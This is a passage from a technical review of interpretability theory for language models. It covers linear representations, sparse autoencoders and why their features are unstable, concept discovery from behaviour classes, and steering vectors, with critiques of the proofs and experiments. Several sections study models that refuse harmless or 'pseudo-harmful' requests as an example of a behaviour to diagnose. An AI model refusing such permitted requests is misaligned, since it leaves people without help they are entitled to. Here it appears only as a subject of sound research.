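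*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have activations of different sizes. In that case, only the part of f(x) that affects the predictions has to match between the models, up to a linear map, and the rest can differ in any way. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same predictions or in none of them. One example is whether a linear probe can separate texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

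The theorem helps explain why different laboratories keep finding the same linear patterns, though two real models never agree exactly. But it doesn't explain why the answer should be "all" rather than "none". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the linearity partly to gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which tends to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

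### From predictions to posteriors

Results of this kind compare one model with another. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect a model's activations with the latent factors themselves. They assume that discrete concepts c generate both the text so far and the next token:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summing over all values of c

Here c is a full combination of concepts, such as "French, angry, about kettles". The concepts may have any causal links among themselves, but the model assumes that, once c is known, the text so far gives no further help in predicting the next token. This is a strong assumption because, if a text is about to repeat a phone number, the phone number has to be one of the concepts.

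The main theorem relates f(x) to the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each combination given the text. It assumes a perfect predictor and the diversity condition, and also that the text and next token almost determine the concepts, so that the most probable combination has probability 1 − ε with ε close to zero. The derivation begins with Bayes' rule, which holds for every c:

p(y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | c) / p(c | x, y)

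Take logarithms and average both sides over c, weighting each combination by p(c | y). Then subtract the same equation for y₀, which again removes Z(x):

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σ (p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)) log p(c | x) + constant − remainder

The remainder collects the terms that contain log p(c | x, y). With d suitable tokens one can solve for f(x), and if the remainder is negligible the result is

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

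where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for all texts. If this is right, several familiar findings follow from it. Two texts that differ in one binary concept differ in f(x) along a fixed direction, a linear probe can read the concept, and adding a steering vector amounts to changing the posterior.

Liu and colleagues add two conditions in order to discard the remainder. The main one is that p(c | y) hardly differs between the chosen tokens. But the sum meant to carry the information is built from those same differences, so it shrinks too.

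A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is French or English, and the two languages are equally common. Token A has probability 0.02 in French and 0.01 in English, while token B has probability 0.01 in French and 0.02 in English. The table compares log p(A | x) − log p(B | x), which fixes one coordinate of f(x), with the value the formula gives without the remainder.

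| Probability that the text is French | Actual value | Value from the log posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.53 |
| 0.9999 | 0.69 | 3.07 |

The approximation is good while the language is in doubt, but the theorem is about the case where the language is nearly certain, and there the approximation is poor. The actual value levels off because token A is at most twice as likely as token B, no matter how certain it is that the text is French. Choosing more similar tokens shrinks the values in both columns but barely changes their ratio.

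In the example, a linear probe can still find a French direction, because f(x) moves along a line as the text becomes more clearly French. But the position on that line doesn't record the log posterior. When there are several concepts and little doubt about any of them, f(x) is close to a fixed vector for each combination. Whether sentiment then has the same direction in French and in English depends on whether it shifts the log probabilities of tokens by the same amounts in both, which is a fact about language that the theorem doesn't establish.

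### Tests on simulations and real models

In the simulations, Liu and colleagues drew binary concepts from random causal graphs and converted them into binary observations. They trained a small network to predict one hidden observation from the others, then measured how well a linear classifier could read the concepts from the network's features. With three concepts in a chain, the classifier's accuracy rose as the network saw more observations, as expected if these determined the concepts more fully. The classifier could still read the concepts when there were four to eight of them and when the graphs were denser.

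For real models, they used 27 binary concepts from Park and colleagues, such as "accept/accepts", "actor/actress" and "April/avril", each with 4 to 228 word pairs. For every concept, they computed the average difference between the two words' activations and trained a linear probe. They then took the dot product of each difference vector with each probe's weight vector, which gives a 27-by-27 matrix. If each probe responds only to its own concept, this matrix is close to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

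It was close to the identity for Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion, and models from the Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The pattern remained in a test that computed the differences from half of the word pairs, trained the probes on the other half, and compared the result with probes trained on shuffled labels. It also appeared for eight other concepts, including true versus false and toxic versus neutral.

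This is decent evidence that many concepts have their own directions at the final layer. It is weak evidence for the theorem, because any theory in which concepts are directions predicts the same matrix, and the test does not depend on log posteriors. The data also consist of isolated words rather than passages.

Their check of the assumptions is less reassuring. They estimated that the tokens' concept distributions differ by 0.08 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied these differences by |log ε| to bound part of the remainder. The products were all below 0.09. However, they used 0.75 in place of ε, which the theory requires to be near zero. That was the 5% quantile, so the value was even higher for most examples. The products were small because |log 0.75| is only 0.29. If ε had been 0.01, a typical difference of 0.2 would have given a product of 0.92.

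The theorem also covers only the final layer, but developers usually steer the middle layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear structure often emerges in the middle layers and can fade or change before the output.

### Concept Component Analysis

Even if the log-posterior formula held exactly, it would be hard to use. Its list has an entry for each combination of concepts, so 27 binary concepts would need 2²⁷, or about 134 million entries. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, aim for a shorter list, with one entry for each value of each concept, which comes to 54:

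f(x) ≈ A (log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(zₙ | x)) + b

where zᵢ is a single concept. The extra step is that when a text almost determines every concept, the joint probability is approximately the product of the separate ones, so its logarithm is a sum.

This step fails for correlated concepts. Suppose 99% of reviews describe a working kettle and a calm customer, and 1% describe a broken kettle and an angry customer. The log probability of "broken" and "angry" together is −4.6, but adding their separate log probabilities gives −9.2. The sum remains twice the true value however small the 1% becomes. The problem with the remainder also carries over to this proof, because the lemma meant to remove the remainder actually shows that the informative sum goes to zero.

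The method is therefore best judged by its results. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with two changes. The encoder is linear followed by a normalisation step, with no function that sets negative values to zero. The sparsity penalty applies to an exponential-like function of each feature instead of the feature itself, because the features represent log probabilities. A log probability of 0 means a probability of 1, so a feature at zero would stand for a concept that is certainly present, not absent as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

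Liu and colleagues trained 32,768 features on the final layer of five small models. To score them, they trained a supervised probe for each of the 27 word-pair concepts, matched each concept to the feature that correlated best with the probe's output, and averaged the correlations. The table compares their best version with two sparse autoencoders. The "top-k" autoencoder keeps the 32 largest features for each input, and the "p-annealing" autoencoder changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training. Each cell gives the average correlation, then the reconstruction error (lower is better).

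| Model | Concept Component Analysis | p-annealing | top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 7.6 | 0.65 / 7.7 | 0.59 / 22.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 / 5.3 | 0.74 / 5.7 | 0.70 / 22.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 / 3.6 | 0.76 / 6.4 | 0.71 / 22.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.77 / 6.2 | 0.68 / 2.7 | 0.68 / 42.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 / 6.0 | 0.73 / 3.1 | 0.70 / 15.1 |

The correlations favour the new method on every model. The better autoencoder reconstructs Gemma and Qwen more accurately.

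The correlations may not mean much. Random features also score well when the best match to at most a few hundred words is picked from 32,768 features, and the comparison includes no random baseline. The comparison may also be unfair, even though every method has the same number of features. A top-k autoencoder sets nearly all its features to zero on any input, whereas nearly all of the new method's features vary, which gives it more chances to match a word by luck. The scoring procedure also exponentiates all features before correlating them, which suits a method whose features are meant to be logarithms.

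Other tests avoid some of these problems. On simulated data with five binary factors, the new method's correlation was 0.81, against 0.64 for the p-annealing autoencoder. In a patching test on Pythia-70M, which replaced 10,000 final-layer activations with their reconstructions, the new method generally preserved the model's next-token predictions better than the autoencoders did. Classifiers trained on the new features often did better across 113 tasks with between 4 and 128 labelled examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as translated text, they did better in nearly every case.

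The paper also tests whether texts determine concepts. Probes on the two larger Pythia models mostly left less than 0.15 bits of uncertainty about each of the 27 concepts, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. That is low for one concept, but the theorem requires the total uncertainty about all concepts to be near zero, and a thousand independent concepts at 0.1 bits each would add up to 100 bits.

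The theory also doesn't guarantee that the method finds the right features. Recovering them uniquely would require further conditions on the matrix A, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models satisfy those conditions. They claim to have identified only a linear mixture of the concepts. The method relies on the sparsity penalty to separate this mixture into single concepts, as a sparse autoencoder does.

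### What a capable agent has to learn

A different argument starts from what a system can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The proof works by inferring an agent's beliefs from its decisions. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. An experimenter announces that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the total chance of rain is q + (1 − q)p, where p is the natural chance. If the agent starts taking the umbrella once q passes 0.375, it is acting as though p = 0.2. If the experimenter then intervenes on the clouds and this threshold changes, the agent is treating clouds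 as a cause of rain. With enough interventions, the experimenter can recover the whole causal graph of the variables that matter to the decision. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered graph and probabilities are approximate.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and responds almost optimally to each one. Training a language model to predict text does not guarantee this. The model may learn a good deal about interventions, because its training data come from many sources and include descriptions of experiments. But low error on that mixture of text does not imply low error after an arbitrary intervention on the process that produces the text.

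*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers a wide range of multi-step goals instead of changes to the environment. An agent that reliably achieves these goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

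The 2025 theorem has two limits. First, an optimal agent that cares only about the next step need not learn the transition probabilities, and plain next-token prediction looks more like that case. Models trained to carry out long tasks come closer to meeting the theorem's premises, but only for the kinds of goal they reliably achieve. Second, the transition probabilities don't always determine whether one part of the environment causes another.

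In both theorems, "learned" means that someone could reconstruct the world model from the agent's choices. The reconstruction need not correspond to a direction or any other simple structure in the agent's activations.

### What a posterior over a concept leaves open

Even if f(x) did encode the posterior over the concepts, those concepts would not necessarily be the causes of the text. Let sentiment and formality be binary, and define "matched" to be true of texts that are positive and formal or negative and informal. The pair (sentiment, matched) sorts texts into the same four classes as (sentiment, formality), so it has the same four joint probabilities. The theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* therefore holds for one pair exactly when it holds for the other, although few people would call "matched" a cause of the text.

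The theorem also does not determine causal direction, because it allows any graph among the concepts. Nor does it show whether the model uses a concept. At the final layer, changing f(x) in almost any direction changes some token's probability, so nearly everything encoded there is "used" in a trivial sense. A direction for French at that layer may only reflect that French words are about to become likely, and earlier layers could have reached that prediction without representing the language itself. At those earlier layers, a probe can read information that the model does not use, as the experiment with the hidden Markov model suggested.

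### Features that are not single directions

Models probably encode many features as directions in their activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons. Networks consist largely of linear maps, which can easily read and alter a direction, and normalisation between layers rescales activations, which favours storing information in their direction rather than their length. Interventions along single vectors have also changed sentiment, refusal and other behaviour. But the same paper considers it "almost certainly false" that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions. If a network tracks more concepts than it has dimensions, some of them must share directions, and other features lie along curves.

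In the best-known case, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year on another. Intervening on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models were using the circles to answer.

Circular representations of the days of the week are compatible with the idea that activations reflect a posterior. A text that leaves some doubt about the day usually makes days close to the most likely one more probable than distant ones. The seven lists of log probabilities, one for each day that could be the most likely, therefore form a ring. The ring lies in or near a plane that a linear map can pick out, but no single direction in that plane represents the day. Moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different vector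 from moving from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector can move every day one day later.

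## How can the concepts behind a behaviour be found without labelling them?

A developer must choose a concept and collect examples of it before training a probe or computing a steering vector. These methods are little help when the relevant concepts are unknown, as when a developer wants to find out why a model refuses some harmless requests. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding concepts without labels. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

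### What a sparse autoencoder's training leaves open

The standard training loss is

‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

where a is the activation, â is its reconstruction, and S(f) is a penalty on the feature strengths f, often their sum. The TopK version replaces the penalty with its limit of k active features per input. Nothing in either version refers to what produced the activation. The features will match the latent factors only if those factors happen to give the cheapest accurate description.

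*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sparse autoencoder can merge concepts that a model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six features can describe all nine coloured shapes, with two active at a time. A larger autoencoder could instead learn nine features such as "blue square", with one active at a time. If the original directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate features and √2, or about 1.41, with a merged one. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the merged features, even though colour and shape can vary separately. Something similar seems to happen in practice. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature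 for "Einstein" split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The sparsity penalty also leads to "absorption" when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of the word "short", which starts with S. An autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short" and then leave the general feature off for that word. This lowers the penalty without affecting the reconstruction, but anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S will miss "short". In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only together with another. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser autoencoders.

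Using fewer features causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a single feature for two related factors, one of which occurs in a fifth of the cases where the other does. The learned feature mixed the two because this reduced the reconstruction error, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't stop the mixing.

There are conditions under which the features are unique. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem about TopK-style models that reconstruct the data exactly. If no two different combinations of k features ever give the same activation, and the data are varied enough, the directions are unique up to order and scale. But the theorem's set of examples is enormous. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, it contains more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. The condition on combinations can also fail easily. In a plane with the directions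 (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation (3, 1) is both

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and

2 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some sets of directions, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. So two autoencoders could have the same directions but identify different features in the same text. They also prove that the features are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, the data are varied enough, and the features that occur in the data are close to perpendicular.

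### What changes between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with similar directions for both detection and reconstruction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each). Two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features on Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Some unshared features had clear meanings. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had nothing close to it.

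How many features recur across training runs depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) compared three runs on Pythia-70M. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of the features recurred in all three runs, but with 256 active, only 3% did. More training data also makes features more consistent, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. A version trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched, compared with 29% for a version trained on 50 million.

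Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of different TopK runs and arguing that good design choices can make features consistent. But runs whose features have similar directions can still activate different features on the same text. Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 for TopK runs on Pythia-160M, yet the sets of features active on the same input had an overlap of only 0.40 (shared features divided by all features active in either run). With 40 active features in each run, about 23 were shared.

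Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they often tracked surface details such as fragments of words. Individually they differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. They were different axes for the same part of activation space, just as a round cloud of data can be described by rotated axes. This is fairly reassuring, as long as the concept a developer cares about is among the stable features.

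Even a feature that appears in every run may be wrong, since the loss favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" however many times we train. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On real language models, they also tested autoencoders with some components held at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing one attribute of the output (0.73 against 0.72). A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

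### Starting from one behaviour

A sparse autoencoder attempts to list everything an activation encodes. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, look for a much shorter list, namely the concepts that determine one chosen behaviour. In their running example, each prompt contains a short biography and asks a language model whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually says yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountants and lecturers, it is more likely to say yes if the person is a man. The probability of "yes" therefore falls into four ranges, which give four behaviour classes:

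| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| **High-income occupation** | A | A |
| **Medium-income occupation** | B | C |
| **Low-income occupation** | D | D |

The aim is to recover gender and occupation from the model's activations, given only the class of each prompt.

The method relies on a thought experiment called an interchange intervention. Take one biography from class k and another from class l, and replace the value of a single concept in the first with its value in the second. A concept is the causal differentiating concept for the change from k to l if it meets two conditions:

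- **Sufficient**: for some pair of biographies, swapping this concept turns class k into class l.
- **Necessary**: swapping any other single concept never does so, whichever pair one picks.

Gender meets both conditions for the change from B to C, because changing an accountant from male to female changes the class, while swapping one medium-income occupation for another does not. Occupation meets both conditions for the change from A to B. Changing a lawyer to an accountant moves only men from A to B, since a female accountant is in class C, but the sufficient condition needs to hold for only one pair.

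Goyal and colleagues make two assumptions about the list of concepts z. The logit-linear assumption is that

p(class k | z) ∝ exp(w_k · z)

so each class has a fixed vector of weights w_k for the concepts. The 1-sparse assumption is that every concept is the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes.

### The training objective and its guarantees

An encoder maps the final-layer activation to a short vector ẑ, with one coordinate for each concept. This narrow layer is called a bottleneck, and it has only two or three coordinates in the experiments. The training objective has two parts. A prediction loss makes ẑ useful for predicting the class with a logit-linear classifier. A shift loss then encourages single-concept differences between classes. For classes k and l, the learner guesses a shift δ, a vector with only one non-zero entry, and training reduces

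min ‖ẑⱼ − ẑᵢ − δ‖

where the minimum is over examples i in class k and j in class l. For classes B and C, for instance, the learner looks for a man and a woman whose vectors differ in only one coordinate. Across all pairs of classes, the shifts must between them use every coordinate.

The theorem for the prediction loss states that ẑ = Az + b, so the encoder recovers the concepts up to an affine map. The proof reuses the subtraction from the comparison of two language models, with behaviour classes in place of tokens. If the classifier matches the true probabilities, then for a reference class 0

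(q_k − q₀) · ẑ = (w_k − w₀) · z + constant

where q_k is the classifier's weight vector for class k. Recovering d concepts therefore takes at least d + 1 classes.

Adding the shift loss is supposed to strengthen this result, so that the concepts are recovered up to permutation and scaling. Suppose two examples differ only in concept r, and their learned vectors differ only in coordinate s. Then A maps the axis of concept r onto the axis of coordinate s, so column r of A has a single non-zero entry. If this holds for every concept, A can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

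Both proofs have weak points. The affine result depends on the exact class probabilities, but the method assigns each prompt to one class. If the concepts fully determine the class, any encoder that separates the classes well can bring the prediction loss close to zero, including one that distorts the concepts nonlinearly.

The proof for the shift loss has a gap when concepts are continuous. Suppose gender and occupation are scores, and a biography at (0.2, 0.2) is in class B while one at (−0.2, −0.2) is in class C. The two differ in both concepts, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, they differ in only one coordinate. Similar pairs exist for the other classes, so a rotated representation can reduce the shift loss to zero. The proof excludes this representation by applying the necessary condition to the learned coordinates, but the loss does not enforce that condition. In practice,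 Goyal and colleagues use a stricter version, which takes an example from one class, draws five from the other, and reduces the distance to the best match. Most examples then need an approximate match, rather than a single pair being enough, which probably favours the true axes.

### Simulated data and real biographies

In the manuscript they submitted to NeurIPS, Goyal and colleagues first tested their method on 20,000 simulated samples from two or three Gaussian factors, mixed by linear or nonlinear functions. They compared it with two encoders, one trained only to reconstruct the data and one trained to predict the class as well. With two factors and a nonlinear function that mixed both into most of the observed variables, their method had a disentanglement score of 0.90, while the encoder with class prediction scored 0.02. With three factors, the gap was smaller (0.89 against 0.54), and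 the two had almost the same MCC (0.89 against 0.86).

The next test used 20,000 real biographies from the BiasBios dataset, which labels each one with a gender and an occupation. Goyal and colleagues grouped the occupations into three income levels and simulated the probability of "yes" using the pattern in the running example. Only the activations came from the language model, so the experiment tests whether the method can find gender and occupation among everything else in the activations, not whether it can explain a model's own behaviour. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

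| Method | MCC | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Reconstruction and class prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Method of Goyal and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two features that best predict the class | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature for each concept | – | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The method also scored well on disentanglement with Qwen-7B (0.80) and DistilBERT (0.91).

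The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection with 32,000 features per layer, and the table shows their disentanglement scores at the best layer. Averaged over layers, the two features that best predicted the class scored only 0.08. For the last row, which is a best case, Goyal and colleagues used the true labels to choose one feature for gender and one for occupation. Even those two features contained much less information about the concepts than the learned encoder did. One likely reason is that the autoencoder has separate features for individual jobs, so no single feature covers the income level.

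The comparison is somewhat unequal because the autoencoders learned from general text, while the encoder was trained on the four classes. The encoder with class prediction is a better comparison because it used the same class labels. Its disentanglement was only 0.05, so the shift loss made a difference.

However, the class labels already reveal a lot about the concepts. Classes B and C are the men and the women in medium-income occupations, so a probe trained to distinguish B from C is a gender probe. A probe trained to distinguish A from D is an occupation probe. Goyal and colleagues do not compare their method with these simpler probes. They also chose the number and size of the encoder's layers by maximising disentanglement on validation data, which requires the true concept labels. A developer without concept labels could not do this, and might get worse results.

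### The refusal study

To try the method on a behaviour with unknown causes, Goyal and colleagues collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound dangerous but aren't. A pseudo-harmful prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. They estimated how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to respond to each prompt with a phrase such as "I am sorry" or "I cannot", and grouped these probabilities into high, medium and low. The encoder had two coordinates and was never given the prompts' categories. It used the settings that had worked best on the biographies.

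In a plot of the two coordinates, the three categories of prompt formed separate groups that lined up with the axes. Goyal and colleagues interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. This makes sense because harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts share alarming topics but differ in intent, while pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in topic. The plot for Qwen-7B was similar.

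But there were no true concept labels to check it against, and the picture is weak evidence. The shift loss rewards differences along single axes, and the shifts have to use both coordinates. Even if refusal depended only on how alarming a prompt sounds, training would still favour spreading the three classes over two axes. The categories also came from different datasets, so an axis could reflect prompt length or style. Changing a coordinate inside the model and measuring refusals would be a stronger test, but Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work.

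A further problem is that the axis called harmfulness may represent the model's decision to refuse rather than its judgement of harm, because the encoder is trained on classes based on refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, 2025) reports that a model can internally judge a request to be harmless and still refuse it. These classes group such a request with harmful ones. They also count a harmful request as harmless if the model answers it, although this is the sort of case a developer would most want to detect.

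### When one concept at a time is not enough

The 1-sparse assumption rules out some simple behaviours. Suppose a model refuses a request only if it is about weapons and also asks for instructions. Changing a question about the history of weapons into a request for instructions produces a refusal, and so does changing the topic of a recipe request to weapons. Changing either concept can turn "answer" into "refuse", so neither is necessary under the definition, and the behaviour has no causal differentiating concept. Finer classes could solve this, for example if the model answered the history question with a warning and the recipe request without one. But rules that combine conditions are probably common in safety training, and a developer who doesn't know the concepts can't check whether the classes are fine enough.

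The classes also determine which concepts the method can find. They can come from an expert or from clustering the model's output probabilities. In the salary example, if the clustering merged B and C into one medium class, occupation alone would explain all the classes. The encoder would then not need to keep gender, and an audit would miss the gender bias. Splitting classes further can also cause problems, because if noise in the probabilities caused a split, the encoder would be trained to find a concept that explains the noise.

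Developers also have to choose the number of coordinates in advance. If there are too few, the encoder must blend or drop concepts, and if there are too many, it must fill the spare ones with something because the shifts are required to use every coordinate. Under the theorem, the three classes in the refusal study can identify at most two concepts. If the language of the prompt or a role-playing scenario also affected whether Llama refused, two axes could not have shown that effect separately.

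## Does separating the factors make steering more reliable?

Goyal and colleagues' encoder finds concepts behind a behaviour, but it doesn't supply vectors for changing them. Developers usually compute steering vectors from contrasting labelled examples, which doesn't prevent the vectors from changing other properties too. If identifiability theory could show which vectors change only one concept, steering might have fewer side effects and need fewer labels.

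### Recovering only the concepts of interest

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) was an early work connecting causal representation learning with research on large pretrained models. Its theory drops the aim of recovering every latent factor and covers only the concepts someone wants, because real data may have a huge number of factors, many of which may mean nothing to people.

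Suppose each data point x has a representation z, with x = g(z). A concept is a matrix A, and its value for x, called a valuation, is b = Az. The simplest concept, an atom, has a single row a, so its valuation is one number, a·z. If a measures redness, the representations of all pictures with redness b lie on the flat surface a·z = b. The concept "small and red" needs two rows, one for size and one for redness.

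The method uses one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. To collect pictures with redness near b, someone goes through the unfiltered pictures and keeps those that look about right. Because such judgements are noisy, the filter reweights the original distribution p(z) instead of cutting it off sharply:

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²)

Filtering only selects among existing data, so it is not an intervention. Filtered data are easier to collect than interventional data, but this theorem doesn't show that the causal links between concepts can be recovered from them.

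Subtracting log densities removes the unknown functions p and g, as in the earlier proofs about environments:

log p_b(x) − log p(x) = −(a·z − b)² / 2σ² + constant

One filtered dataset therefore gives only the distance between a·z and b, so a picture that is slightly too red looks the same as one that is not quite red enough. A second dataset, filtered for a different redness, resolves this, because subtracting one equation from the other cancels the squares and leaves a linear function of a·z. One atom needs three datasets, including the unfiltered one. Two atoms can need as few as four: all pictures, red things, small things, and things that are both red and small (with different target values).

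In general, n + 2 datasets suffice to identify the valuations of n atoms up to order, scale and a shift, if the filters combine the atoms in enough different ways. Earlier theorems required about as many datasets as z has coordinates. For five atoms in a representation with 1,000 coordinates, the requirement drops from about a thousand datasets to seven.

In simulations with two to four atoms, Rajendran and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.94 to 0.99 and an MCC of 0.86 to 0.98. In one setting the R² was 0.99 but the MCC was only 0.86. The learned coordinates contained nearly all the information about the atoms, but apparently still mixed them somewhat.

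### Why an average can point towards truth

Rajendran and colleagues use the same geometry to explain Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a steering technique that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. ITI relies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and record the activations of its attention heads (the parts of each layer that move information between tokens).
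2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, and keep the heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true answers.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the head's activation while the model generates text.

Suppose truth is an atom a, with true answers near a·z = b₁ and false ones near a·z = b₀. Subtracting the activations for a false answer from those for a true answer to the same question then gives a shift towards truth, which is the same for every question, plus whatever else distinguishes the two answers, which varies. Averaging these differences over many different questions cancels the varying part and leaves a vector parallel to a.

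However, averaging only cancels differences that have no consistent direction. If true answers tend to be more cautious than false ones, the steering vector will also make the model more cautious. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that truthfulness and helpfulness are compound concepts that share some atoms.

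If every difference contains the same shift towards truth, a weighted average should work as well as a plain one. Rajendran and colleagues therefore give more weight to training questions that resemble the current question x:

η(x) = Σᵢ (λ(x)·λ(xᵢ)) Δᵢ = Mλ(x)

Here Δᵢ is the difference for training question xᵢ, and λ(x) is a vector that summarises the meaning of question x. The matrix M = Σᵢ Δᵢλ(xᵢ)ᵀ, called a steering matrix, can be computed in advance. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The last column measures how far steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

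| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| ITI with the probe's direction | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| ITI with the average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The average difference beat the probe's direction, as expected from the explanation, but it changed the model much more. The steering matrix gained another 0.7 percentage points, or about six questions out of 817, while the KL divergence rose by half. Ordinary ITI might have done as well if it had changed the model as much. Rajendran and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It doesn't test their theorem, because they assume that training has already given the model a suitable z, and they use labelled answers to find the direction for truth.

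### Sparse shift autoencoders

Pairs of texts that differ in exactly one known concept take a lot of work to write. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. In one of its examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of their five concepts: the descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture.

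They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, z = Dc, where z is now the model's final-layer activation at the last token and each column of D is the direction of one concept. Subtracting the two activations in a pair gives

δz = D δc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts. Shape and object cancel out because they are the same in both phrases. This helps because a model may represent more concepts than its activation has coordinates, which would make it impossible to recover c from z by linear algebra alone. The method only needs the concepts that ever change within a pair to have linearly independent directions.

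The autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, both of them affine (a linear map plus a constant):

δ̂c = W₁(δz − b₂) + b₁

δ̂z = W₂ δ̂c + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖δz − δ̂z‖², subject to a limit β on the average number of non-zero entries in δ̂c. If the method succeeds, each column of W₂ is a steering vector for one concept. A developer can find out what each column changes by adding it to the model's activations and reading the output.

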